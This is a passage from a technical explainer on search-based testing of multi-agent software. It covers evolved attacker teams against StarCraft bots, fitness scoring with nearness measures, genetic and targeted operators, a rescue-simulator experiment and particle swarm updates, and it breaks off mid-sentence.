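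Blackadar and Denzinger tested entries from the 2010 StarCraft AI competition in three scenarios. In scenario 1, each side had nine zealots, which fight at close range. Scenario 2 used flying units: mutalisks, which shoot, and scourges, which explode on contact with an enemy. Scenario 3 was the battle with 28 marines and medics a side, on a larger map with ramps and high ground. The test could require a minimum number of survivors as well as a win, because the opponent's mistakes were not always clear from a narrow victory.

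The search variant with group macros won all ten pairings of an opponent with a scenario. The other two variants won only one pairing between them, when the variant with single-unit macros beat FreScBot in scenario 2. The table gives the generation in which the variant with group macros won, with the number of surviving attack agents in brackets. Generation 0 is the random starting population, and a dash marks a pairing that was not part of the comparison.

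| Opponent | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreScBot | 8 (6) | 0 (6) | 3 (24) |
| ChaosNeuron | 8 (3) | 3 (8) | – |
| UTPABroncScript | 8 (6) | 5 (8) | – |
| Windbot | 2 (6) | – | – |
| ItClusters | 3 (4) | 5 (9) | – |

FreScBot had won both of the competition tournaments that these scenarios came from. In scenario 3, it sent its marines forward in a long line without stopping to regroup. The attack agents gathered often, so they advanced slowly but stayed together. The armies met at the top of a ramp on the attackers' side, where FreScBot's marines arrived in small groups, had less chance of hitting anything and were too spread out for their medics to help much. The attackers lost only four of their 28 units.

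In scenario 1, FreScBot split its units into three groups, apparently to search for the enemy, and did not reunite them when the fighting began. UTPABroncScript waited in a corner in both of its scenarios. When the attackers approached in scenario 1, it sent out only a few units at a time, and the rest did not react when those units were attacked.

With group macros, the search beat FreScBot in scenario 2 in generation 0, before it had improved any plan. With single-unit macros, it took five generations. Group macros and some luck were therefore enough in this case. The search did have to improve its plans in the other nine pairings, but without a test of random plans that include group macros, it is hard to tell how much of its success there came from evolution and how much from the macros.

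The ten pairings leave out the entries that crashed. Seven programs entered scenarios 1 and 2, and two of them also entered scenario 3, which makes 16 pairings in all. Six of these ended in crashes:

- Sherbrooke crashed in all three scenarios, at the start of a new game and before either side had given an order. Blackadar and Denzinger suspected that it did not clear its memory between games.
- Windbot crashed in scenario 2 as soon as it had lost its last unit. Its developers may have assumed that the game would end at that moment, but it continues for one more frame.
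- MSAILBOAT crashed in scenario 1 when the attackers were down to one unit, and in scenario 2 a few seconds after they came into view.

The crashes did not depend on macros, so even the variant that won no battles exposed a serious fault in six of the 16 pairings.

### What macros can hide

A macro contains the tester's idea of how to attack. The StarCraft test includes "gather" and "team attack" because its designers knew that concentrated forces tend to win. This saves an enormous amount of searching, but it steers the search towards failures that the tester could already partly imagine. Macros could miss a failure like the penalties in FIFA-99, because a tester might include "dribble towards the goal and shoot" but would hardly think of "leave the player with the ball to the computer". MSAILBOAT's crash in scenario 1 required the attackers to lose nearly all their units, which happens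 less often the better they play.

Keeping the basic actions in the list is a partial safeguard. In scenario 2, random basic moves scattered the attackers' flying units, which made it hard for FreScBot's scourges to do much damage. No macro existed for spreading out, and "gather" would have pulled the units together.

But group macros can crowd out basic moves even when both are available. Suppose each of 28 units picks at random from ten options, one of which is "gather". In any given second, the chance that at least one unit picks "gather" is about 95%, and that one choice overrides every other unit's plan. The encoding can still represent a plan that depends on one unit wandering off alone, but the search will seldom run it.

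Moraes and Lelis (2017), in *Asymmetric Action Abstractions for Multi-Unit Control in Adversarial Real-Time Games*, studied a stricter version of this trade-off in a simulator of StarCraft battles. They started with programs that let units use only moves suggested by ready-made scripts. With unlimited time, a player who can choose from all legal moves can never do worse than one limited to scripts, because the scripted moves are among the legal ones. With 40 milliseconds per decision, scripts help a great deal in large battles because there is little time to examine other moves.

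Moraes and Lelis compromised by letting a few units use every legal move and keeping the rest on scripts. This worked best with four free units, chosen for having little health left relative to the damage they could do. Programs that did this won 92% of their battles against two programs that used only scripts. Part of the gain came from a second stage of search that the opponents lacked, but with that stage restricted to scripts, the win rate reached at most 74% against one opponent and 78% against the other.

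They were trying to win games rather than find faults, so the result applies to testing only by analogy. A tester could try something similar by exempting a few attack agents from group macros. Those agents would follow their own lists of basic moves while the others fought as a team. The search might then find a failure that depends on one unit acting strangely.

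## How does the search measure closeness to a failure?

Most attacks will not cause a failure, especially at the start, however the tester encodes them. The search has to identify the unsuccessful attacks that came closest so that it can build on them. Chan and colleagues proposed a way to score this closeness in their football test, and the later corner-kick test also used it.

### The fitness formula

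The tester supplies a failure condition and a nearness measure. The failure condition can apply to a single moment, such as whether the game has entered an error state, or to a whole stretch of play, such as whether a team scores from the kickoff without losing the ball. The nearness measure is a number that the program calculates after every step of the run. It gets lower as the run gets closer to the failure.

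For a run of m steps, the formula is

score = j, if the run first meets the failure condition at step j;

score = near(1) + near(2) + … + near(m), if it never does.

Here near(i) is the nearness measure after step i, and a low score is good. Three runs of a football attack might score as follows:

| Run | Nearness after steps 1, 2 and 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps getting closer to a goal | 40, 25, 10 | 75 |
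| Loses the ball at step 3 | 40, 25, 100 | 165 |
| Scores a goal at step 3 | not counted | 3 |

Once a run succeeds, its score is the number of steps it took, and the search prefers lower scores. It therefore prefers a goal reached at step 3 to one reached at step 12. Chan and colleagues wanted short attacks because it is easier to work out why they succeed. Short attacks may also be easier to reproduce. Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026), in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, cut unnecessary parts out of tests that had caused failures in a lift system, a mobile robot and a robot arm. The shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals, because the removed parts had introduced chance effects of their own.

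Adding up the values after every step also rewards attacks that stay close to the failure. A run with the values 40, 10 and 40 comes just as close as the first run in the table, but its total is worse, at 90 instead of 75. A score based only on the closest approach would be the same for both runs. The separate values also show where a run went wrong. In the second run, the value jumps from 25 to 100 after the third action.

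Summing the nearness measure over a run penalises plans that involve waiting. In the harbour attack, intruder B waits six minutes while intruder A draws the patrol boat away. If the measure is B's distance from the pier, taken once a minute, waiting 3,000 metres away adds 18,000 to the score. This does no harm once the plan works, because a successful run scores only its number of steps. Until then, the search may drop a promising decoy plan in favour of one in which B rushes straight in and gets caught.

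### Repeated runs

If the tested system involves chance, the tester runs each candidate attack several times and adds up the scores. *On Customizing Evolutionary Learning of Agent Behavior* (Denzinger and Schur, 2004) uses the average instead, which gives the same ranking if every candidate has the same number of runs.

The total does not always favour attacks that succeed often, though it should. Suppose plan A succeeds at step 12 in nine runs out of ten and scores 900 in the other. Its total is 9 × 12 + 900 = 1,008. Plan B never succeeds but scores 90 in all ten runs, so its total is 900. The search ranks plan B higher because its total is lower, although a tester would prefer plan A.

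Chan and colleagues wrote that the total guarantees progress towards attacks that often succeed, provided that unsuccessful runs score much more than the number of steps. This is not enough, because the scores of unsuccessful runs must also be fairly similar. Multiplying the nearness measure by 100 makes every unsuccessful run score thousands, but plan B still ranks higher, with a total of 90,000 against plan A's 90,108. The bad run scores ten times as much as a near miss, which is enough to cancel out nine successes. Without the multiplication, if the bad run had scored 500, plan A would have ranked higher with a total of 608.

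A simple remedy is to add a fixed amount to the score of every unsuccessful run. If that amount is 100, plan A totals 1,108 and plan B totals 1,900. Chan and colleagues' program instead counted each candidate's successful runs and reported every candidate with more than a set number. The tester would still have heard about plan A, but the search might have discarded it before it could improve.

### The kickoff test

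In the kickoff test, the nearness measure was the distance from the player with the ball to the opponents' goal, multiplied by a penalty factor. The factor depended on which of four zones the player was in:

- Zone 1 ran from the opponents' goal to the edge of the penalty area.
- Zone 2 covered the rest of the third of the field nearest that goal.
- Zone 3 covered the rest of that half.
- Zone 4 was the attackers' own half.

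If none of the attackers had the ball, the program used the position of the player who had it last. If they went two steps in a row without it, the program set the nearness measure to a fixed value higher than any position on the field could produce.

Chan and colleagues made the factor slightly higher near the goal because they wanted the attackers to stay back for a while and draw the defenders off guard. Suppose the factor is 1.3 in zone 1 and 1.2 in zone 2. A player 17 metres from the goal, just outside the penalty area, gets 20.4. One metre closer, just inside the area, the value rises to 20.8. Moving closer still lowers the value overall, but less than it would with equal factors. In all the scoring sequences, the attackers played around midfield for some time before a long pass forward, but it is hard to tell whether the zones caused this without a test of other factors.

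The search ran each sequence ten times and set it aside if it led to a goal every time. Every series of searches found at least one such sequence. In one series, the search found three that began the same way and left an attacker with one defender and the goalkeeper to beat. In the first, the goalkeeper fouled the attacker, but the ball rolled into the goal. In the second, which evolved from the first, the attacker tricked the goalkeeper with a feint and dribbled the ball into the goal. In the third, he used the feint and then shot into the empty net, so the defender had no chance to catch up.

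Chan and colleagues added the filter of 100 replays because the game's poor random number generator made ten goals out of ten weak evidence. Such a filter would be useful even with a perfect generator, because the search tries so many sequences. A sequence that scores 70% of the time has about a 3% chance of scoring ten times in a row. Among a thousand such sequences, about 28 would do so by luck, and each of those would have less than a 2% chance of scoring at least 80 times in 100 new runs. The extra runs add little work, since only the few sequences that the search has set aside are replayed.

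### When the simulator itself is unreliable

The game in the kickoff test was random by design, but simulators can also vary unintentionally, for example because of rounding errors or because parallel processes finish in a different order. In *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025) ran 128 driving scenarios ten times each in the simulator CARLA, using driving software whose own randomness they could control. In 31.3% of the scenarios, the number or type of safety violations changed from run to run. At one junction, the car got through safely in one run, got stuck in another, hit a car in a third, and hit both a car and a motorcyclist in a fourth. A simpler simulator, MetaDrive, showed no such variation in a separate set of tests.

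Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, found that repeated runs of the same test could give different scores in all five of their test set-ups. Depending on the set-up, the score varied notably in 4% to 68% of tests, and the verdict switched between pass and fail in 1% to 74%. They ran each test several times and kept its best score instead of adding the scores up. This revealed 12 to 888 more failures than running each test once, partly because a test that runs several times has more chances to fail.

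Taking the best score would solve the problem with plans A and B, since their best scores are 12 and 90. But a plan that succeeds at step 12 in only one of ten runs would also score 12. The best score suits a tester who wants to know everything that could go wrong, while the sum is better for finding failures that a developer can reproduce and fix.

The best score can also come from a fault in the simulator. In one of Amini and colleagues' examples, a car drove normally in one run of a test, but in another run it veered off the road for no apparent reason and crashed into a building. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) proposes running every test in more than one simulator. The search then looks for tests that have good and similar scores in all of them, so that a fault in one simulator is less likely to be mistaken for a failure of the car.

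All of these methods use up the search budget. With ten runs per candidate, a budget of 200 runs is enough for only 20 candidates. A tester can save runs by trying each candidate once or twice and repeating only the promising ones, but may then discard a good attack that happened to do badly in its first runs.

### Misleading measures

A nearness measure can also point the search in the wrong direction. Denzinger and Schur saw this outside software testing, when they used a genetic algorithm to teach simulated hunters to catch prey on a grid. They scored the hunters with the same formula, measuring nearness as the distance from the hunters to the prey and ignoring obstacles. A hunter behind a wall may have to move away from the prey to get around the wall, but every step away made the score worse. Many searches therefore got stuck with a hunter pressed against the wall.

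The new measure traced two L-shaped routes to the prey and added up their squares, counting an empty square as 1, a square with a moving agent as 10 and one with an obstacle as 15. The share of searches that learned to catch the prey rose from 65% to 88% in one scenario and from 55% to 92% in another. In a harder scenario, where a second hunter blocked one of two passages, it rose from 10% to 37%. An intruder that has to go around a breakwater to reach a pier would present the same problem.

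Denzinger and Schur concluded that adding a missing feature, such as obstacles, helps much more than measuring an existing one more precisely. Part of their evidence for this is questionable. They compared three distance measures on open ground, and the one they considered crudest, the larger of the horizontal and vertical distances, had the highest success rate, 90%. Straight-line distance reached 84%, and the sum of the horizontal and vertical distances reached 79%. But their hunters could move diagonally, so the first measure was the most precise of the three on this grid, because it gives exactly the number of moves a hunter needs to reach a square.

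A measure can also capture only one of the conditions that define a failure. *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?* (Sorokin, Safin and Nejati, 2024) tested an automated parking system by having a pedestrian walk across the car's path. The system had to keep a minimum distance from people whenever the car was moving faster than a set speed. A search that measured only distance could settle on runs in which the car stops next to the pedestrian, which isn't a failure, so the paper measured both the distance and the car's speed at the closest point.

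Rewards unrelated to the failure are riskier still. *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2020) describes tests in which a learning program gets a reward for choosing likely events, so that it finds realistic failures. Without a nearness measure to balance this reward, the program may learn to choose only likely events and never find a failure.

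### Flat scores

Some scores don't show the search which direction to go. *Causes and Effects of Fitness Landscapes in System Test Generation* (Sahin, Zhang and Arcuri, 2025) gives the example of a program that does something special only when its input x equals 42. If the score records only whether this happened, 41 and 7 score the same, and the search can only guess. Researchers call a region where neighbouring candidates have the same score a plateau. If the score is instead |x − 42|, then 41 scores 1 and 7 scores 35, so the search can reach 42 through small changes to the input.

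The kickoff test assigns the same value for losing the ball wherever the opponents have it, which creates a plateau. Summing the values across steps reduces this problem, because a sequence that keeps the ball for 20 steps receives that value less often than one that loses it after five. The search can therefore still move toward sequences that keep the ball longer.

For some failures, nobody knows how to measure closeness. The StarCraft programs that crashed gave no warning that a tester could have measured. Conversations are also hard to measure, and tests of language-model agents may use a second model to grade them.

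Some methods can search without a good measure. Koren and Kochenderfer used Go-Explore, an algorithm that stores the situations it has reached, returns to them and explores further from there. In a simulation of a car and a crossing pedestrian, it found failures without measuring the distance between the car and the pedestrian, in scenarios that other learning methods could not solve. *SHIFT* (2026) detects a plateau, compresses it so that a small step is enough to cross it, and restarts the search outside. This worked on a range of test programs, but it requires inputs that can be stretched or squeezed, such as a boat's speed, and so does not suit a list of separate actions such as "pass" and "shoot".

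### Several goals at once

The parking test had two goals, a short distance and a high speed. One way to combine goals is a weighted sum:

fitness = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ,

where f₁ to fₙ are the scores on the n goals and the weights w₁ to wₙ reflect their importance. If low is good, the tester has to reverse the sign of any score that should be high, such as the car's speed.

Scores measured in different units are hard to combine. Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, note that a car's speed in kilometres per hour and its engine speed in revolutions per minute can mask each other. If a run is 10 km/h and 500 revolutions per minute short of a failure, the plain sum is 510, and almost all of it comes from engine speed. The tester can divide each score by its largest possible value, but Denzinger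 and Schur found that this value was often hard to determine or far above anything that occurred in a run, so they divided most of their scores by the value at the start of the run instead.

The weights are also hard to choose. When Denzinger and Schur rewarded an oddly shaped hunter for facing the prey, its success rate rose from 36% to 68% with a weight of 1, but only to 45% with a weight of 100. In a herding task, rewarding the hunter for keeping two prey together raised the success rate from 14% to 29% with a weight of 1 and to 41% with a weight of 10. *Search-based Software Testing Driven by Automatically Generated and Manually Defined Fitness Functions* (2022) reports a similar sensitivity in a tool that combines an automatic score with one written by an engineer. In 34 of 39 test problems, the balance between the two scores affected how often the search found a failure. The difference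 between the best and worst settings was 24 percentage points on average and as much as 62.

Pareto comparison avoids weights. One attack is better than another only if it is no worse on any goal and better on at least one. Suppose three attacks on the parking system bring the car to these points:

| Attack | Closest distance to the pedestrian | Car's speed at that point |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.5 m | 1 m/s |
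| Q | 1.5 m | 2.5 m/s |
| R | 2 m | 2 m/s |

Q is better than R on both goals, so the search can drop R. Neither P nor Q is better than the other on both goals, so the search keeps both and may later combine the closeness of one with the speed of the other.

A Pareto search can help even if the tester knows the right weights. *The Weights can be Harmful* (Chen and Li, 2022) gives an example with two equally weighted goals, where lower scores are better. Candidate B scores 8 and 2, an average of 5, and candidate E scores 5 and 5.5, an average of 5.25. A weighted search ranks B higher, although E is closer to the best solution that exists. A Pareto search keeps E and discards B, because another candidate scores 7 and 2.

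Chen and Li then compared the methods on 38 software engineering systems and projects, in 604 combinations of problem, weights and budget. Given enough time, Pareto search found significantly better solutions in up to 77% of cases, even though Chen and Li judged the results by their weighted sum. Weighted search reached a moderately good solution sooner. That speed matters for agent tests, where each run can take minutes. With only 200 runs, as in the StarCraft test, a weighted sum may well be the better choice.

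*TESTNAV* (2026) also favours Pareto search. It looks for input changes that harm a system's performance as much as possible while being as small as possible. Its Pareto search scored 0.704 on a measure of how quickly each method found all the best trade-offs, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.557 for a simple search using one combined score and 0.510 for random search. This measure suits Pareto search, which is designed to find all the best trade-offs, so a tester who needs only one serious failure may benefit less.

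Pareto comparison also becomes less useful as the number of goals grows. If scores on different goals are unrelated and there are two goals, one of two random attacks will beat the other on both goals half the time. With ten goals, one will beat the other on all of them only about once in 500 comparisons, so the search has almost no basis for preferring any attack. A tester with many goals can instead rank the goals by importance and use the less important ones only to break ties.

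## How does a genetic algorithm improve a group of attackers?

Once every plan in the random first generation has a score, a genetic algorithm builds new plans from the better ones. Each plan covers all the attack agents, so the algorithm selects whole teams, and an agent that did well in a bad team gets no separate credit.

### Choosing parents and survivors

In tournament selection, the program draws a few plans at random and makes the best of them a parent. Kidney and Denzinger drew three from a population of seven. If no plan is drawn twice in the same tournament, the best plan in the population wins 43% of tournaments, the second best 29%, the third 17%, the fourth 9% and the fifth 3%. The two worst plans never win, because any group of three contains a better one.

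Roulette-wheel selection instead gives each plan a slice of a wheel in proportion to its fitness, and spins the wheel once for each parent. This requires higher scores to be better, so if lower scores are better, the program has to convert them first, for instance by dividing 1 by each score. In the football example with scores of 3, 75 and 165, the plan that scored a goal would then get about 95% of the wheel. The fitness formula gives successful runs very low scores, so after the first success the program would select almost nothing else. A tournament uses only the order of the scores, so winning by 72 points gives a plan no more advantage than winning by one.

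The program also needs a rule for which old plans to keep. Kidney and Denzinger let new plans replace the worst ones. In the delivery test, Hudson and colleagues copied the best 10% of each generation into the next, then produced 30% of the new generation by crossover and the other 60% by mutation. Both methods keep the best plan from being lost by accident, but they can also keep a plan that scored well only by luck, unless the program runs it again.

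The delivery test searched for the greatest possible inefficiency, so it had no failure condition to end the search. To decide when to stop, Hudson and colleagues ran one trial search for each number of orders, noted the generation after which results seemed to stop improving, and ran the other searches for that many generations. For the basic system, this was 40 generations with two orders and 200 with ten.

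### Crossover and mutation in a team

Kidney and Denzinger's crossover cuts the lists of all attack agents at the same position. Suppose that the two intruders in the harbour each make one move a minute for six minutes. The pier is to the north and the open sea to the east. The program cuts both parents after minute 3:

| Plan | Agent | Minutes 1 to 3 | Minutes 4 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent 1 | A | west, west, east | wait, wait, wait |
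| | B | wait, wait, wait | wait, wait, wait |
| Parent 2 | A | north, north, north | east, east, east |
| | B | north, north, north | north, north, north |
| Child | A | west, west, east | east, east, east |
| | B | wait, wait, wait | north, north, north |

Neither parent works well. In parent 1, A starts to lure the patrol boat away but stops, and B never sets off. In parent 2, both intruders rush in together. In the child, A turns and keeps heading out to sea, and B sets off just after the turn.

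Cutting every agent's list after the same minute keeps together the actions that the agents take at the same time. If the program had cut A's list after minute 3 but B's after minute 1, B would have waited one minute and then set off north, before A had turned.

Mutation in this scheme also changes the whole team. The program picks one position and gives every agent a different action there. At minute 3 of the child, A's "east" might become "south" and B's "wait" might become "north". B would then start a minute earlier, which may help, but A would also turn away a minute later, which may not. A mutation operator that worked on one agent at a time could try B's earlier start without changing A's list.

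The same position in two agents' action sequences is the same moment only if the agents act at the same times. If each action has its own delay, A's third action may come at minute 3 and B's at minute 12, and cutting both sequences after the third action would separate moves that belong together. Kidney and Denzinger left operators for timed actions to future work.

Hudson and colleagues used a different crossover in the delivery test. For each position in the list, a coin toss decided which parent supplied the order and its time. Cutting the lists at a single point would have made little sense because the program sorted the orders by time only before a run, so the first half of a list was not necessarily the first half of the day.

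### Changing a plan where it went wrong

A cut at a random position doesn't use the record of the run, so for their football test, Chan and colleagues added targeted operators that do.

The program looks for the first action after which the nearness measure rises by at least a set threshold. It then cuts or mutates the list at a random position within a window just before that action. Suppose a football attack has 50 actions, and the nearness measure after each of the first five is 60, 55, 58, 45 and 100. The threshold is 20 and the window is three actions long. The rise from 55 to 58 is too small to count. The rise from 45 to 100 after the fifth action, when the attackers lose the ball, exceeds the threshold, so the program changes the list at action 2, 3 or 4.

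The window is there because the fifth action may not have caused the failure. A pass can fail because an earlier move took the player too close to a defender. When the program runs a plan several times, the ball may be lost at a different point in each run, so the operator picks one of these points.

A random mutation would fall inside this window only 6% of the time. 90% of the time, it would change one of the 45 actions after the fifth, which is too late to save the attack because a goal did not count after the other side gained possession. Chan and colleagues reported that early experiments without targeted operators were not very successful, though they thought this needed more analysis.

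Some of that analysis comes from the rescue simulator, where the result was different. *Evaluating Different Genetic Operators in the Testing for Unwanted Emergent Behavior* (Denzinger and Kidney, 2006) compared several operators in tests of a student team and found that fairly standard ones, some for whole teams and some for single agents, were sufficient to find the unwanted behaviour. Targeted operators might still have found it sooner. A single mistake also matters less there than in football. A football attack ends when the attackers lose the ball, whereas an agent that wastes a round in the rescue simulator can still obstruct the other team in the next. Targeted operators probably matter most when success depends on a long unbroken series of good actions.

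They also have drawbacks, which Chan and colleagues acknowledged. The tester has to set the threshold, the windows and the share of targeted changes, and the search is more likely to settle too early on a local optimum, a plan that scores better than all similar plans but worse than some very different one. In the harbour, the best plan for rushing in might get B to within 300 metres of the pier. The decoy attack requires A to approach, A to turn away and B to wait, and any one of these changes alone may make the score worse. If variants of the rushing plan fill the population before the search finds the decoy, crossover mostly produces more rushing plans.

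Targeted operators add to this risk because they keep the opening of a plan and make most of their changes in a few places, as Denzinger and colleagues expected with the corner kick. Using standard operators as well keeps some variety in the rest of the plan.

Other targeted operators use knowledge of how the tested system works. In the test of the delivery advisor, the advice could do harm only if an order on the break list resembled the setup order that had led to that advice. On a 10 × 10 grid, a random change to a pickup point has about a 1% chance of matching a particular order's pickup point. Hudson and colleagues therefore wrote a mutation that changes one order in each list at the same time, giving the two either the same pickup point or nearly the same time. Half of the mutations in this test were of this kind.

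In one of the resulting attacks, each list had four orders and included pickup points F and J. The advised vehicle ignored the break-list orders at both points, so the other vehicle had to serve them. Hudson and colleagues took such examples as evidence that targeted operators are important. The examples show the operator's intended effect, but measuring how much it helped would require a comparison with a search that didn't use it.

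### The rescue-team experiment

Kidney and Denzinger tried the whole method on ARES 2, a teaching simulator for university courses on multi-agent systems. Kidney also used ARES in a master's thesis, *Learning of cooperative behavior for multi-agent software testing* (2006), to study how a group of attackers can learn to coordinate.

ARES simulates a city after an earthquake. Each square of a grid holds a stack of rubble and survivors. A certain number of agents must dig on the same square in the same round to clear a piece of rubble. Agents and survivors lose energy and can die. The instructor can change the rules each semester, for example by letting agents sleep anywhere to recover energy or forcing them to find a charging point. This stops students from copying last year's solutions, but the instructor may not know what a good solution to the new rules looks like.

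Grading is hardest when several teams share a city. If the instructor always uses the same partner team, students can tune their agents to that team. Kidney and Denzinger instead evolved partners for the student team they were testing. They ran one series of searches for the most helpful partners and another for the most harmful.

Each simulation had two student agents, two attack agents and 50 rounds. Every agent had one second per round to decide, so a run took about 200 seconds. A search with seven plans and ten generations took five hours, which was enough time for about 90 runs.

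There was no failure condition, so the fitness was always the sum of the nearness measure over the rounds, and lower was better. The helpful search rewarded attack agents for staying close to the students' agents and for every survivor that earned the students points. For the hostile search, the nearness measure was the number of such survivors so far. A single point for the students exceeded the threshold for the targeted operators, which then changed the actions the attackers took just before the students scored. If the students first scored in round 12 and a change delayed this to round 20, the next targeted change would be to actions just before round 20.

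Summing the count over all rounds gives early rescues more weight than late ones. A survivor rescued in round 5 adds 1 to the fitness in each of the 46 rounds from then to the end, while four survivors rescued in round 45 add only 24. The hostile search would therefore rank a plan that allows four late rescues above one that allows a single early rescue, even though the students score more points with four rescues. The lowest scores it found may therefore not be the lowest possible.

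Kidney and Denzinger built three special worlds by hand and had ARES generate three random ones with 99 survivors each. The table gives the student team's score in each world, or the better of the two scores where two copies of the team worked side by side.

| World | Student team alone | With a second copy of itself | With helpful attack agents | With hostile attack agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
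| Special 1 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| Special 2 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Special 3 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 1 |
| Random 1 | 11 | 8 | 12 | 6 |
| Random 2 | 12 | 9 | 13 | 8 |
| Random 3 | 14 | 11 | 16 | 10 |

In special worlds 1 and 3, the student team working alone saved as many survivors as two agents could. World 1 had eight survivors, but two lay under rubble that took three agents to clear, so the team scored six. World 3 had nine survivors, one of them out of reach for two agents, so the team scored eight. Helpful attack agents raised the scores to seven in world 1 and nine in world 3 by digging when the students' agents expected them to. Hostile attack agents cut the scores to two and one.

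Special world 2 is the exception. The students' team scored four points both alone and against hostile attack agents. The team was already doing poorly alone, given that the world had 13 survivors and only three were certain to need more than two agents. With a second copy of their own team, the students scored eight points, twice their score with hostile partners.

The choice of baseline also matters in the random worlds. The students' teams scored four or five points lower with hostile attack agents present than when working alone, but they also scored three points lower when working alongside a second, non-hostile copy of themselves. Deliberate hostility therefore accounts for only one or two of the points lost. Kidney and Denzinger attribute the smaller effect in these worlds to the large number of survivors, since two attackers cannot block every opportunity.

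The student team might score low only because attackers reached the survivors first, so a low score alone does not prove that the team is faulty. The recorded runs showed that in most worlds, the students' agents detected that the others were not cooperating and began to rely only on themselves. In special worlds 1 and 3, they did not. When an attack agent came near, they sometimes failed to dig out survivors they could have reached without help. After a while they stopped doing anything, although they had enough energy and time to rescue more people.

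This is emergent misbehaviour in the strict sense, because the same agents performed as well as possible in both worlds when alone. An instructor could replay the run and look for the rule that left them idle. But the experiment covered only one student team and had no random attackers for comparison, so less than five hours of evolution might have been enough to confuse these agents.

### Adding attackers one at a time

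The rescue search evolved both attackers together from the start. This gets harder as the team grows, because three attackers with 1,000 possible behaviours each have a billion combinations. *Vulnerability Testing In Wireless Ad-hoc Networks Using Incremental Adaptive Corrective Learning* (Bergmann, 2014) deals with groups of attackers in mobile ad-hoc networks, where devices relay each other's messages without a central station. The tested agents were the network's ordinary devices, and the attackers were devices an adversary had slipped in among them.

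Incremental adaptive corrective learning starts with a few attackers and adds more as the search goes on. Each new attacker first adapts to the existing ones, and then the search improves the behaviour of all of them together. In the example with 1,000 behaviours per attacker, fitting three attackers one at a time means choosing among 1,000 options three times. The joint stage still has a billion possible combinations, but it starts with attackers that already work together to some extent.

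In the harbour example, this could produce a decoy. A search with one intruder trains A to get as close to the pier as it can before the patrol boat catches it. When B joins, it does best by coming in from the other side while the patrol boat is busy with A. A is now a decoy, although its plan hasn't changed, and the joint stage can then train it to lead the patrol boat further away. The approach is less promising for attacks where each member is useless without the others, because the first attacker's score doesn't improve when it learns its part.

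A communication protocol requires each device to do certain things, such as answer a request or forward a message, but a random plan will often ignore these duties. In the "corrective" part of the method, the program changes each behaviour so that it meets every obligation the tester has not chosen to exploit. Suppose a tester wants to know whether false information about routes can disrupt the network. If the attackers also fail to forward ordinary messages, that failure may slow the network, and the tester cannot tell whether the false routes had any effect. This correction goes further than the remainder trick in the football tests, which made sure that an agent's chosen action was legal but never required the agent to respond to anything.

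Bergmann tested the method in case studies of three different applications of mobile ad-hoc networks, and each time it found attacker behaviours that led to poor network performance. It also produced concrete attacks on a system that helps cars avoid collisions by exchanging messages. These results show that the method works on more than one kind of network, but not whether it is faster than evolving a full team from the start. A tester could settle that by giving both methods the same network and search budget.

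*Focusing Learning-Based Testing Away from Known Weaknesses* (Fleischer and Denzinger, 2017) later applied the method to wireless networks on farms and added a penalty for attacks that resemble known ones.

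## How does a particle swarm search for attacks?

A particle swarm improves plans by moving them through a space, so the tester first has to write each plan as a row of numbers.

### An attack as a point in space

Suppose each of the two intruders in the harbour carries out three actions, and four numbers give each action's time, type, heading and speed. The whole plan is then 24 numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in a 24-dimensional space. Neighbouring points are plans that differ slightly, for instance because B sets off at minute 11 instead of 10.

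The number of coordinates depends on the attackers' plan, not on how complicated the tested agents are. *Automated Testing of Physical Security* similarly argues that applying machine learning to a surveillance system itself creates a problem with too many dimensions to solve, while learning attacks on the system is manageable.

### The update rule

Each particle stores its position, its velocity and the best position it has visited. After each round, the program updates every coordinate separately:

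v′ = wv + c₁r₁(p − x) + c₂r₂(g − x)

x′ = x + v′

The symbols mean the following:

- x is the present value of the coordinate, and x′ is the next one.
- v is the velocity, meaning the amount added to the coordinate in the last round, and v′ is the amount to add now.
- p is the coordinate's value at the best position this particle has visited.
- g is its value at the best position that any particle in the group has visited.
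- w is the inertia weight, which sets how much of the last change carries over.
- c₁ and c₂ set the strength of the pull towards p and towards g.
- r₁ and r₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1, which the program draws afresh for each update.

When a boat's speed is one of the coordinates, the velocity for that coordinate is how much the search changes the speed from one round to the next, not how fast the boat sails.

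Suppose x is the minute at which intruder B sets off. It is now 10, and the last round raised it by 2. This particle's best attack so far had B leaving at minute 16, and the best attack in the group had B leaving at minute 20. With w = 0.7, c₁ = c₂ = 1.5, r₁ = 0.4 and r₂ = 0.6,

v′ = 0.7 × 2 + 1.5 × 0.4 × (16 − 10) + 1.5 × 0.6 × (20 − 10) = 1.4 + 3.6 + 9 = 14,

x′ = 10 + 14 = 24.

B now sets off at minute 24, later than in either of the good attacks. This can be useful because the best time may be later than both. If it isn't, p and g pull the particle back, though not necessarily at once. If the random numbers stay the same and the swarm finds no better attack, the next two values are 25.4 and 15.9. The value rises at first because the particle keeps much of its previous velocity.

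### Speed limits and boundaries

Large jumps can carry a particle past a good region, so many programs limit the velocity. *Automated Unit Test Case Generation* (2025), a review of methods that write tests for small pieces of code, gives 20% of the width of the search space as a common limit. If the harbour run lasts 30 minutes, B's departure can move by at most six minutes per round. The change of 14 minutes is cut to six, so B sets off at minute 16. A tight limit makes particles less likely to skip good regions but slows the search. At 20%, a particle needs at least five rounds to cross the whole range.

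A particle can leave the legal range even with a speed limit. If the run lasted only 22 minutes, for example, a plan for B to depart at minute 24 would leave B in place for the whole run. The program can move such a particle to the boundary or reflect it back inside. Moving particles to the boundary is simple, but it can fill the swarm with extreme plans, such as ones where B leaves in the final minute and has no time to reach the pier.

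Brown (2005), in *Vulnerability Analysis of AIS-Based Intrusion Detection Systems Using Genetic and Evolutionary Hackers*, describes another way to restrain the swarm. The program leaves out w and multiplies the whole new velocity by a constriction coefficient,

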